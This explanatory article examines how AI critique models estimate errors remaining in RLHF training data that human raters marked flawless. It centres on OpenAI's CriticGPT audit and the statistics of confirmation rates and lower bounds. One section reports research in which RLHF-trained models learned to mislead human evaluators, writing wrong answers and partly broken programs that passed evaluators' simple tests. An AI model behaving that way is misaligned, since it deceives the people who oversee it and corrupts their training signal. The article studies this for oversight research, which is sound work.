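# Using AI critics to estimate how many errors remain in training data that human raters called flawless

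## What does "rated flawless" mean, and what does a critique model add?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are built on language models, which first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Companies then train the models further to give answers that people find useful and correct. In much of this further training, paid raters score the model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Some answers with the top score still contain errors.

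A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and describes flaws in the answer. A company can run a critic on answers that its raters have already approved, then have people check the flaws it reports. OpenAI did this in 2024 with answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Each flaw that the checkers correctly confirm is an error that the original rater missed. Estimating how many errors both the rater and the critic missed is harder, and the estimate depends on how the ratings are produced, how often the critic misses real flaws, and how often it reports false ones.

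### From a score to a trained model

The training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them (about 13,000 training prompts). Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, the contractors ranked them, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the ranking (33,000 prompts). Finally, the model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to raise its scores. This last step used no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors'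 rankings.

The detour through people's preferences exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a proxy signal for exactly this reason. The link between the preferences and the reward does have a formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its standard form:

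$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the number the reward model assigns, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer gets a reward 2 points higher than the other, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that these predictions match the raters' choices.

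Suppose a rater sees two answers to a programming question. One has a clear layout, a friendly explanation and a subtle bug, and the other is terse and correct. The rater misses the bug, gives the first answer the top mark and gives the second something lower. The reward model then learns to score the buggy answer higher than the correct one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the final step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others, so in this case training rewards the bug and penalises the correct code. If both answers contain the same bug and the rater misses it twice, the comparison carries no information about the bug.

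A single mistaken rating does little damage, because the reward model averages over tens of thousands of them. Errors that raters systematically miss do more harm, because the reward model learns a consistent blind spot the same way it learns a consistent preference.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They put two small open models through RLHF, one for answering questions about long passages and one for writing programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students up to ten minutes to judge each program. With a reward model fitted to human judgements of the same reading task, the readers approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. The students' approval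 rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The share of answers that were correct barely changed.

In a pilot study for the programming half of the experiment, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The training reward reflected this habit by giving credit to any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, and the model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators designed. The models, at about seven billion parameters, were much smaller than a commercial assistant, and the time limits were strict, so the size of the effect may well not carry over. Even so, the result matters for any audit of approved answers, because after some rounds of RLHF the errors still in the training data are likely to be the ones that raters find hard to see.

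### What the top mark certifies

An answer counts as rated flawless when the person who first reviewed it gave it the top rating. Wen and colleagues distinguish between what a company wants to reward, which is correctness, typically established by several experts with no time limit, and what it can feasibly collect, which is the opinion of one person with limited time. A "flawless" rating is the second kind. It means that one contractor, given their knowledge and patience that day, found nothing worth marking down.

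*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested how well human reviewers find errors, using contractors from the same pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. Some contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. These are planted errors, which someone adds to an answer on purpose to measure how often a reviewer or a critic finds them. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, though they declined only 4%. They still found far fewer of the planted bugs than the critics did.

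After reading the human critiques, the researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes, in this order. Contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a critic. They sometimes lacked specialised knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the planted bugs were also hard. The researchers judged this from their reading and didn't measure how much each cause contributed. If the order is right, though, reviewers could probably have found a good part of the missed bugs with a longer review.

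Those figures describe people who were writing code reviews, and a rater who only has to score an answer probably spends less than fifty minutes on it. Most of the "flawless" answers in the 2024 audit were not code, so years of Python experience don't show how well the raters knew the subject. However, planted bugs are harder to find than the bugs ChatGPT produced by itself and raters had already caught, so the test may understate how well reviewers do on everyday answers.

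Press reports since then give some idea of other raters' working conditions. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report on contractors who evaluate Google's Gemini models. They had been allowed to skip questions far outside their expertise, but new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A Guardian article of September 2025, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), quotes a Gemini rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words per response. Google disputes that this work feeds into training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes its statement that the ratings help the company measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The Google reports are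 therefore evidence about raters' working conditions, and weaker evidence about training data.

More recently, Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported in September 2026, from leaked documents, that OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the models. They rate several versions of each answer on a scale of one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. But they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, and their guidelines mostly concern matters such as flattery, emojis and stock AI phrasing. A seven on that project is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true. In a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) describes an anonymous contractor with experience at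 various AI companies who admits to either choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. One person's account doesn't show how common this is, and nothing shows that the raters of 2024 worked under Project Lily's rules. Still, interpreting any top mark requires knowing what the rater was instructed to check.

More raters would help only up to a point. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. A reviewer who checks the eligibility rules passes the answer, while one who thinks about the citizen's next step fails it. Five reviewers who all check only the eligibility rules will agree with each other and miss the omission.

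### What a critic takes in and puts out

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. The general problem of how people can supervise a model more capable than they are is called scalable oversight, and critics are one proposed remedy. OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model trained mostly on code with planted errors. Given a question and an answer, it writes plain text that quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

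OpenAI's example starts with a request for a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution converts the path to its full form, then uses startswith() to check that it begins with the characters "/safedir", and raises an error if it does not.

The check is insecure because startswith() compares characters, not directory names. The path "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so the function opens it even though it lies in a different directory. The function can also be fooled by a symbolic link (a file that merely points to another location), because a link inside the safe directory can lead anywhere on the machine while its own path still begins with "/safedir". The function nevertheless passes the tests that a hurried reviewer would try, opening a file in "/safedir/subdir" and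 refusing one in an unrelated directory. CriticGPT's comment quotes the line with the check, calls it insecure, names both routes around it and recommends os.path.commonpath(), which compares whole directory names, or some more robust method. The recommended function fixes only the first problem. To fix the second, the programmer also has to resolve the links before comparing.

Another comment in the same critique criticizes the function for opening files for reading only, which the request never ruled out, and then warns about opening files "without a specific mode", although the code specifies one. A further comment warns that printing error messages could expose internal details, which is true in some settings but minor here. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstates the severity of these issues. A nitpick is a reported problem that is real but too small to matter, and a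 hallucinated flaw is a reported problem that does not exist. A critic's output typically mixes these with real finds, so a person has to check it. If that person agrees with a hallucinated flaw, the mistake is called a false acceptance.

### The rates, on one set of counts

Estimating how many errors remain requires several percentages that are easy to confuse because they divide by different totals. In an invented example, human raters call 1,000 answers flawless, but 100 of them contain a real, substantial error. The other 900 are sound, which includes answers whose only fault is a nitpick. A critic reads all 1,000 and flags 320, meaning it reports at least one problem in each.

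| | Critic flags it | Critic does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer has a real error | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Answer is sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

- The true error prevalence is the share of all answers rated flawless that really contain a substantial error: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The flag rate is the share of all audited answers in which the critic reports at least one problem: 320 of 1,000, or 32%.
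- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain an error: 50 of 320, or about 16%.
- Recall is the share of answers with a real error that the critic flags: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The false-flag rate is the share of sound answers that the critic flags: 270 of 900, or 30%.

The critic flags 30% of sound answers, which is its false-flag rate. But because there are nine sound answers for every faulty one, about 84% of its flags land on sound answers, so its precision is about 16%.

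The confirmation share is the share of flagged answers in which a human checker agrees that there is a substantial problem. The confirmed-error rate is the share of all audited answers that are flagged and then confirmed, which equals the flag rate times the confirmation share. If the checkers judge all 320 flagged answers correctly, they confirm 50, so the confirmation share is about 16% and the confirmed-error rate is 5%. With perfect checkers, the confirmation share equals the precision. Each time a checker wrongly confirms a flag, the confirmation share rises, although the number of errors in the data stays the same.

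All of these rates count answers. McAleese and colleagues use precision more informally, for how likely each separate claim in a critique is to be true, and the two counts can differ a lot. Only one of the three specific comments in the file-path critique identifies a serious flaw, so a count by claim gives about a third. A count by answer gives full credit, because the flagged answer does contain an error. The illustration also assumes that the critic's comment points at the actual error in each of the 50 faulty answers. If a critic flags a faulty answer for an invented reason, a checker who looks only at that reason will reject the flag, and the error will stay in the data.

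In a real audit, the company doesn't have the whole table. It knows only how many answers it audited, how many the critic flagged and how many of those its checkers confirmed. With perfect checkers, those numbers are 1,000, 320 and 50. The audit is meant to find the total number of errors, which is 100, but the other 50 are among the 680 answers that nobody rechecked.

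## What did OpenAI find in ChatGPT training data rated flawless?

OpenAI ran its critic over a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", then asked contractors to check the answers in which the critic reported a problem. In 24% of cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. McAleese and colleagues report these results in a single paragraph. The 24% most likely refers to flagged answers only, and OpenAI never published the share of answers that the critic flagged, so outsiders can't work out what share of all the audited answers had a confirmed error. That share was at most 24% and could have been much lower.

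### How OpenAI trained the critic

Ordinary ChatGPT answers are poor training material for a critic. Many contain no serious error, and when one does, the contractor grading the critiques may not notice it and so can't tell which critiques caught it. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained their critic on planted bugs, of the kind they also used to test human reviewers. A contractor edited a bug into ChatGPT's code, then described it as if they had just caught it in a code review. For example, a contractor might change one comparison in a function that lists all bookings between two dates, so that it leaves out bookings on the last day. A grader can then easily check whether a critique mentions the fault the contractor described.

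OpenAI asked the contractors to check each planted bug against a critic and confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. They updated the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection, so some bugs were checked against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from untouched code. Small models struggled with this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

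The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors typically scored their own critiques higher than independent graders did.

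The rest of the training followed the same steps as ChatGPT's. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The planted bugs seem to have mattered a lot, because critics that OpenAI trained only on unedited code did much worse, at least in tests graded by GPT-4 instead of humans. By a naive extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic.

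Most of the main results in the 2024 paper come from a critic with an added search step. The search produces 28 candidate critiques by forcing the model to keep quoting new parts of the answer and commenting on them. It then adds a bonus for each comment to the reward model's score and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs.

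The audit of answers rated flawless used the plain trained critic, which the researchers call "RL only", without the search, and took one critique per answer. They describe this version as more conservative than ChatGPT on code with naturally occurring bugs: its comments are more often right, but it catches less. The critic's results also vary between attempts, as the three-attempt rule for planting bugs implies, so a second critique of the same answers would probably have flagged some that the first one passed. Both choices probably lowered the number of errors the audit found.

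### What the contractors checked

The answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and most responded to requests unrelated to code. The critic had been trained on answers in which at least half the lines were Python, so the audit partly tested whether a critic trained to find bugs could also find faults in other kinds of answers.

If the critique reported no problem, the answer dropped out of the audit. Otherwise, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. The 24% are the cases where contractors judged that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The cases they didn't confirm presumably include hallucinated flaws, nitpicks, and real faults that would lower the rating only a little, but McAleese and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

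In this design, people mainly filtered what the critic reported. Contractors in the code experiments had more freedom because they could edit a critique that CriticGPT had drafted. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT's, but they weren't more comprehensive. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), CriticGPT improved individual people's performance but could not push the human-AI team past the model alone. That is fair for the number of problems caught, but the teams were more accurate than the model. The number caught matters more for the audit, because any error in an answer that the critic passed stayed in the data, however good the contractors were.

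The 6% comes from a separate exercise, in which a second contractor rated answers that a first contractor had called flawless, with no critique to read. The two exercises differ in too many ways to show that the critic made contractors four times as good at finding errors. The critic was used to select the answers shown to the first group, and those answers were presumably more likely to be faulty. Its critiques also showed the contractors where to look. They may have led some contractors to accept flaws that weren't there, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading hallucinated flaws. The measures also differ slightly. The exercise with the critic recorded whether a particular reported problem lowered the rating, whereas the 6% counts low ratings given for any reason, including a second contractor's stricter tastes.

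OpenAI could have separated these effects by showing some contractors the flagged answers without the critiques. If those contractors had marked down, say, 20% of the answers, most of the gap would have come from the critic's choice of answers. If they had marked down 6%, the gap would have come from the critiques, which could have pointed out real errors or persuaded people of false ones. If OpenAI ran such a test, it didn't report the result.

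The researchers also tried sending contractors the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. This raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated flaws, though they give no numbers. The method is sensible when only a limited number of answers can be checked, but the share of flags confirmed will be higher among the top-scored ones than among the rest.

### 24% of what?

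One sentence in the audit's description begins "In cases where the sampled critique identified a problem" and explains that contractors reviewed those answers. The next begins "In 24% of cases". The natural reading is that both refer to the same cases, so 24% is the share of flagged answers in which contractors confirmed a problem.

As a share of all audited answers, the confirmed-error rate is then

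$$\text{confirmed-error rate} = f \times 0.24$$

where $f$ is the flag rate. If the critic flagged 30% of the answers, the confirmed-error rate was 7.2%. If it flagged 80%, the rate was 19.2%. For every 1,000 answers audited, the numbers come out like this:

| Flag rate | Answers a contractor reviews | Confirmed errors | Confirmed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 60 | 6.0% |
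| 30% | 300 | 72 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 120 | 12.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 192 | 19.2% |
| Second rating without a critic | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |

The last row assumes that the 6% refers to all answers rated flawless, not just those the critic flagged. The wording suggests this, since it mentions only that one contractor had rated the answers flawless. On that assumption, the critic procedure finds more errors than an unaided second rating only if the flag rate is above 25%, because 0.25 × 24% = 6%. If OpenAI instead drew the 6% from flagged answers with the critiques removed, the critic procedure finds more errors at every flag rate.

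The number of human reviews needed to find each error doesn't depend on the flag rate. On the natural reading, a contractor with a critique confirms one error for about every four answers reviewed, while an unaided second rater finds one for about every 17. At a flag rate of 10%, the critic procedure finds fewer errors in total but needs only a tenth as many human reviews. This comparison assumes that a review takes about as long either way and that all the confirmed errors are real. If a third of the confirmations were false acceptances, a contractor would need to review about six answers per real error, still far fewer than 17.

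A flag rate above 25% seems more likely than not, though the evidence is thin. The large majority of the critic's training examples were code with a planted bug, so it had little practice at reading a sound answer and reporting no problems, which suggests a high rate. But the RL-only version was the more cautious one, and the phrase about cases where the critique identified a problem implies that it sometimes found none.

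The 24% could also be a share of all the audited answers. McAleese and colleagues give the 24% and the 6% in the same sentence, with "only" before the 6%, and that contrast works best if both percentages have the same denominator. On this reading, the confirmed-error rate is 24%, and the share of flags that were confirmed is 24% divided by the flag rate. If the critic flagged 30% of the answers, the confirmed share was 80%, which seems too high for a critic working mostly outside the domain it had trained on. If it flagged 80% of them, the confirmed share was 30%, which is quite believable. So this reading is plausible only if the flag rate was high, and in that case the two readings give similar error rates (19.2% and 24% at an 80% flag rate).

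The abstract reports "hundreds of errors" in the data rated flawless. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 999, and each confirmed answer counts once, then a 24% confirmation share implies that contractors reviewed about 800 to 4,200 answers. If the 24% referred to all audited answers, that would be the size of the whole audit, which is small for what the researchers call a large subset of all the ChatGPT training data rated flawless. On the natural reading, in which the 24% refers only to flagged answers, the audit would have covered about 2,800 to 13,900 answers with a flag rate of 30%, or about 8,300 to 41,600 with a flag rate of 10%. This slightly favours the natural reading and a lowish flag rate, but the argument is weak because the researchers may have used "hundreds" loosely, and contractors may have reviewed only some of the flagged answers.

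### How the figure appeared in the press

OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT on 27 June 2024 doesn't mention the audit of flawless data, so a journalist had to open the paper to find the 24% figure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024), published the same day, reported that CriticGPT found errors in "24% of those datasets" and that human reviewers later confirmed them. "Datasets" must be a slip, because the audit covered individual answers. Even with that corrected, the article presents 24% as the share of all the flawless data that contained confirmed errors, and doesn't mention that contractors checked only the answers the critic had flagged. SiliconANGLE stated this as fact, though it is the less likely of the two readings.

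Three other reports leave the figure out. AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024) covers the planted bugs and how often contractors agreed with each other, while The Decoder's *CriticGPT* concentrates on the preference results and the limitations. heise online's *CriticGPT* misstates another result from the study, reporting that people who use CriticGPT perform 60 percent better. The researchers found that contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it about 60% of the time. Since no preference would give 50%, this is a much smaller effect than a 60 percent improvement.

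### What OpenAI did not publish

The flag rate is the most damaging omission, but several others limit what anyone can do with the result.

- **Counts.** OpenAI published neither the number of answers audited nor the number reviewed. The statistical uncertainty of the 24% itself is probably modest. With 800 reviewed answers the usual 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and with 4,200 it is a little over 1, provided the answers are independent of each other. The paper reports intervals for its preference results and none for the audit. Even so, uncertainty about the flag rate matters far more, since moving it from 10% to 80% multiplies the confirmed-error rate by eight.
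- **Types of error.** "Hundreds of errors" lumps bugs in code together with factual mistakes, missed instructions and whatever else the contractors marked down. Most of the tasks weren't code, but that doesn't mean most of the errors weren't. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 audited answers are ordinary text, with confirmed errors in 5% of them, and 400 are code, with confirmed errors in 15%. That gives 30 errors in text and 60 in code.
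- **The threshold.** A problem counted if it "substantially decreased" the rating. How many points that meant, and on what scale, isn't stated, so another company couldn't apply the same standard to its own data.
- **Agreement between checkers.** In the code experiments contractors agreed with each other much better when they had a description of a known bug to refer to. When they compared critiques of low-rated code answers from the real training data, without such a reference, they often disagreed about which critique was better. The contractors in the audit had no reference either. Two people checking each flagged answer separately would have shown how far the 24% depends on who does the checking.

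The researchers also kept the dataset private, on the grounds that OpenAI had used it to train the production version of ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore can't recheck a sample of the answers or run a newer critic on them.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No AI laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the audit on its own top-rated data in 2025 or 2026, though laboratories may run such checks internally, and a repeat could have gone unnoticed in a longer document. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and not "suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had also worked on the 2024 study, so she knew the system well, but the 2025 paper was about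 automatic code review, not the labelling of training data.

The newer reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It can open the whole code base and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. OpenAI did publish a flag rate for this reviewer. It comments on 36% of the proposed code changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code.

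It would be a mistake to borrow the 36% for the 2024 audit and multiply it by 24%, which gives 8.6%. A flag rate depends on how faulty the material is and on how sensitive the critic is, and OpenAI set the sensitivity of the Codex reviewer deliberately low. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a comment should appear only when its expected benefit outweighs its costs, and the net benefit that they want each finding to maximise can be written as

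$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the harm that a correct finding prevents, $V$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $F$ is the harm that a false alarm does. $F$ is large because developers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. The researchers add that automatic checks used in training are instead meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them oversensitive. An audit of training data is probably somewhere in between, because a missed error stays in the training signal, but people still have to check every flag. If 24% of flags are confirmed and $F$ is zero, a flag is worth checking when correcting one bad rating is worth more than about four reviews.

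Multiplying the two Codex percentages also doesn't give a confirmed-error rate, because the 36% is a share of code changes, the 46% is a share of comments, and one change can get several comments. If every flagged change had one comment, about 17% of all changes would have led to a correction. An author's edit is also weaker evidence of an error than a checker's verdict, since people sometimes accept a suggestion because that is easier than arguing.

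About the closest published comparison comes from companies that sell training data and run model checks on their own human-labelled material. Scale AI's *Building Autoraters for Expert Level Reasoning Data* describes adding a panel of debating language models to a process in which two experts had already solved each problem separately. The share of items that the last human reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. These are the vendor's own figures for a product it sells, and they cover PhD-level problems. They also count only what one more reviewer noticed, so neither figure includes errors that both the models and that reviewer missed.

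*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) has a more useful design for the denominator problem. It audits part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference ratings from Anthropic, using the same judge to examine both the flagged items and a random selection. The judge found fault with 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of the random ones. The judge was a language model, so these aren't human confirmations, but the random group gives a baseline for how often it finds fault. OpenAI's 6% can't serve as a baseline for its 24%, because the second raters worked without critiques while the contractors behind the 24% had them.

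## What do confirmed critiques say about the true error rate?

The rate of confirmed errors is a lower bound on the true error rate, provided that the people checking the critiques rarely accept false ones. If a critic finds half of the errors and its checkers are always right, the confirmed rate is half the true rate. But if the checkers sometimes accept false critiques and real errors are rare, the confirmed rate can be higher than the true rate. A company that knows how often its checkers are wrong can correct for this, but the corrected rate still covers only the errors that the critic found.

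### What a flag rate is made of

Let $p$ be the true error prevalence, $s$ the critic's recall and $a$ its false-flag rate. Faulty answers make up a share $p$ of the data, and the critic flags a share $s$ of them, which contributes $s \times p$ to the flag rate. Sound answers make up the remaining $1-p$, and the critic flags a share $a$ of those. The flag rate $f$ is the sum:

$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

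In the invented example of 1,000 answers, $p$ was 10%, $s$ was 50% and $a$ was 30%, so $f = 0.05 + 0.27 = 32\%$.

A company that runs a critic but checks none of its results knows $f$ but none of the other three quantities. A flag rate of 32% could come from error-free data and a critic that flags 32% of sound answers, or from data in which 32% of answers are faulty and a critic that never makes a mistake. A critic that flags 32% of answers at random would also produce that rate, whatever the prevalence.

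*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, along with the automatic gate that decides whether a test conversation has failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier batch of 381, the gate failed 121, or 32%, and in every one of those the chatbot had returned no response. That is a real fault, but the gate hadn't caught any badly handled orders. A language model's notes recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, yet the gate failed none of the 220 because its designers had never connected it to the notes. The flag rate is 57% if one counts the notes and 0% if one counts the gate's decisions.

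A high flag rate can also lead to an overestimate of the true error rate. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions that had reached the correct answer. The researchers warn against treating this as an estimate of how often such reasoning is valid. They had selected the solutions for audit, and about 12% of the rejections depended on facts that the written description of the geometric figure didn't fully settle. People reviewed eight of the rejections and agreed with all of them, but this is limited support for the rest. If 31% of all the rejections were wrong, a random sample of eight would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time. These eight also weren't a random sample, because the critic had been highly confident in each.

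### The lower bound

Now suppose that checkers review every flagged answer and never make a mistake. They reject all the flags on sound answers, so the term $a(1-p)$ disappears and the confirmed-error rate is

$$s\,p$$

Recall $s$ can't exceed 1, so $s\,p$ is a lower bound on the true error rate $p$. In the invented example, the bound is 5% and the true rate is 10%.

Without $s$, the company can't get from 5% back to 10%. All of the following combinations produce the same audit result, with 320 of 1,000 answers flagged and 50 confirmed:

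| True error prevalence | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 28% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 25% | 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 54% |
| 73% | 7% | 100% |

The last row assumes that all 680 unflagged answers are faulty. This is implausible for a working critic, but it is consistent with the audit's numbers.

Medical statisticians call this situation extreme verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive examination only to patients who test positive. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) works through a hypothetical group of 82 patients who each get a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Only the 61 patients with at least one positive scan have a biopsy. CT correctly detects cancer in 26 of the 82 patients (32%) and MRI in 23 (28%). Each share is the product of recall and prevalence, and nobody can separate the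 two without examining the other 21 patients.

Dividing the two products gives the ratio of the scans' recalls, because prevalence is the same for both and cancels. CT's recall is 26/23, or about 1.13, times that of MRI. A company could compare two critics in the same way by running both on the same answers and checking everything that either one flags. It would learn which critic finds more errors, but not how many both miss.

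*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system with the same gap. Experts confirmed 59 hallucinations among the questions that an automatic verifier had flagged, and the researchers measured the verifier's recall against those 59. This method can only overstate recall, because the denominator leaves out errors that the verifier never flagged. The researchers therefore had experts check a separate set of 100 claims for errors that the verifier had accepted.

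### When checkers accept flaws that do not exist

Real checkers make mistakes in both directions. Let $c_1$ be the probability that a checker confirms a real flaw, and $c_0$ the probability that a checker confirms a hallucinated one. For the moment, assume that every flag on a sound answer reports a hallucinated flaw. The confirmed-error rate becomes

$$s\,p\,c_1 + a\,(1-p)\,c_0$$

The first term is still smaller than $p$. The second consists entirely of false acceptances, and it is largest when almost all the answers are sound. To see when the total exceeds the true prevalence, write $s\,p\,c_1 + a\,(1-p)\,c_0 > p$ and move the first term to the other side:

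$$a\,(1-p)\,c_0 > p\,(1 - s\,c_1)$$

The left side of the inequality is the share of all answers that are sound but that checkers count as errors. The right side is the share that are faulty but go uncounted, because the critic missed them or a checker rejected the flag. The confirmed-error rate is too high when the left side is larger, so it is a lower bound on the true error rate only when the inequality fails.

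Two cases that differ only in the number of faulty answers show how much depends on the prevalence. In both, the critic has a recall of 50% and a false-flag rate of 30%, and the checkers have a $c_1$ of 90% and a $c_0$ of 10%.

| Per 1,000 answers | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 100 | 20 |
| Flags on faulty answers | 50 | 10 |
| Flags on sound answers | 270 | 294 |
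| All flags | 320 | 304 |
| Real errors that checkers confirm | 45 | 9 |
| False acceptances | 27 | 29.4 |
| Answers counted as errors | 72 | 38.4 |
| Confirmation share | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| Confirmed-error rate | 7.2% | 3.8% |

At 10% prevalence, the confirmed-error rate is 7.2%, which is below the true rate, as the lower-bound argument implies. But the critic found real errors in only about 5% of answers. The other 27 of the 72 confirmed answers are sound, and a company that lowered all 72 ratings would mislabel them. At 2% prevalence, the confirmed-error rate is 3.8%, almost twice the true rate, and about three quarters of the confirmed errors aren't real.

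The count switches from too high to too low at the prevalence where both sides of the inequality are equal:

$$p^* = \frac{a\,c_0}{1 - s\,c_1 + a\,c_0}$$

With these values, $p^*$ is 0.03/0.58, or about 5.2%. If the checkers accepted 20% of hallucinated flaws instead of 10%, $p^*$ would rise to almost 10%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) derives the same crossover for a single labeller. It uses a language model to estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to posts that break the rules. Such posts are rare, and the researchers found that false positives matter much more than missed violations. If one view in 1,000 goes to a violating post, and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts, the measured rate is 90% too high. Missed violations can lower the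 measured rate by at most the true rate, but false positives can raise it by much more because there are far more innocent posts.

In the critic example, data with no errors would give a confirmed-error rate of $a \times c_0$, or 3%. An audit that reports 3.8% has therefore found only 0.8 percentage points more than error-free data would produce. A reader who sees only the reported rates can't tell that the 3.8% is weaker evidence of real errors than the 7.2%.

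### Correcting for false acceptances

A company can remove the false acceptances if it knows $c_1$ and $c_0$. Write $v$ for the confirmation share and $q$ for the precision. Checkers confirm $c_1$ of the real flaws and $c_0$ of the others, so

$$v = q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q = \frac{v - c_0}{c_1 - c_0}$$

At 10% prevalence, the confirmation share was 22.5%. The corrected precision is (0.225 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 15.6%. Multiplying it by the flag rate of 32% gives 5%, the share of all answers in which the critic found a real error. At 2% prevalence, the same steps give a precision of 3.3% and a corrected rate of 1%. Both corrected rates are again below the true prevalence, so the correction restores the lower bound.

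*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction of the same form for language models that grade other models' answers. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If OpenAI's contractors had the hypothetical $c_1$ and $c_0$ used here, it would turn the 24% in OpenAI's audit into a precision of 17.5%. OpenAI published neither value, so the 17.5% only illustrates the size of the adjustment.

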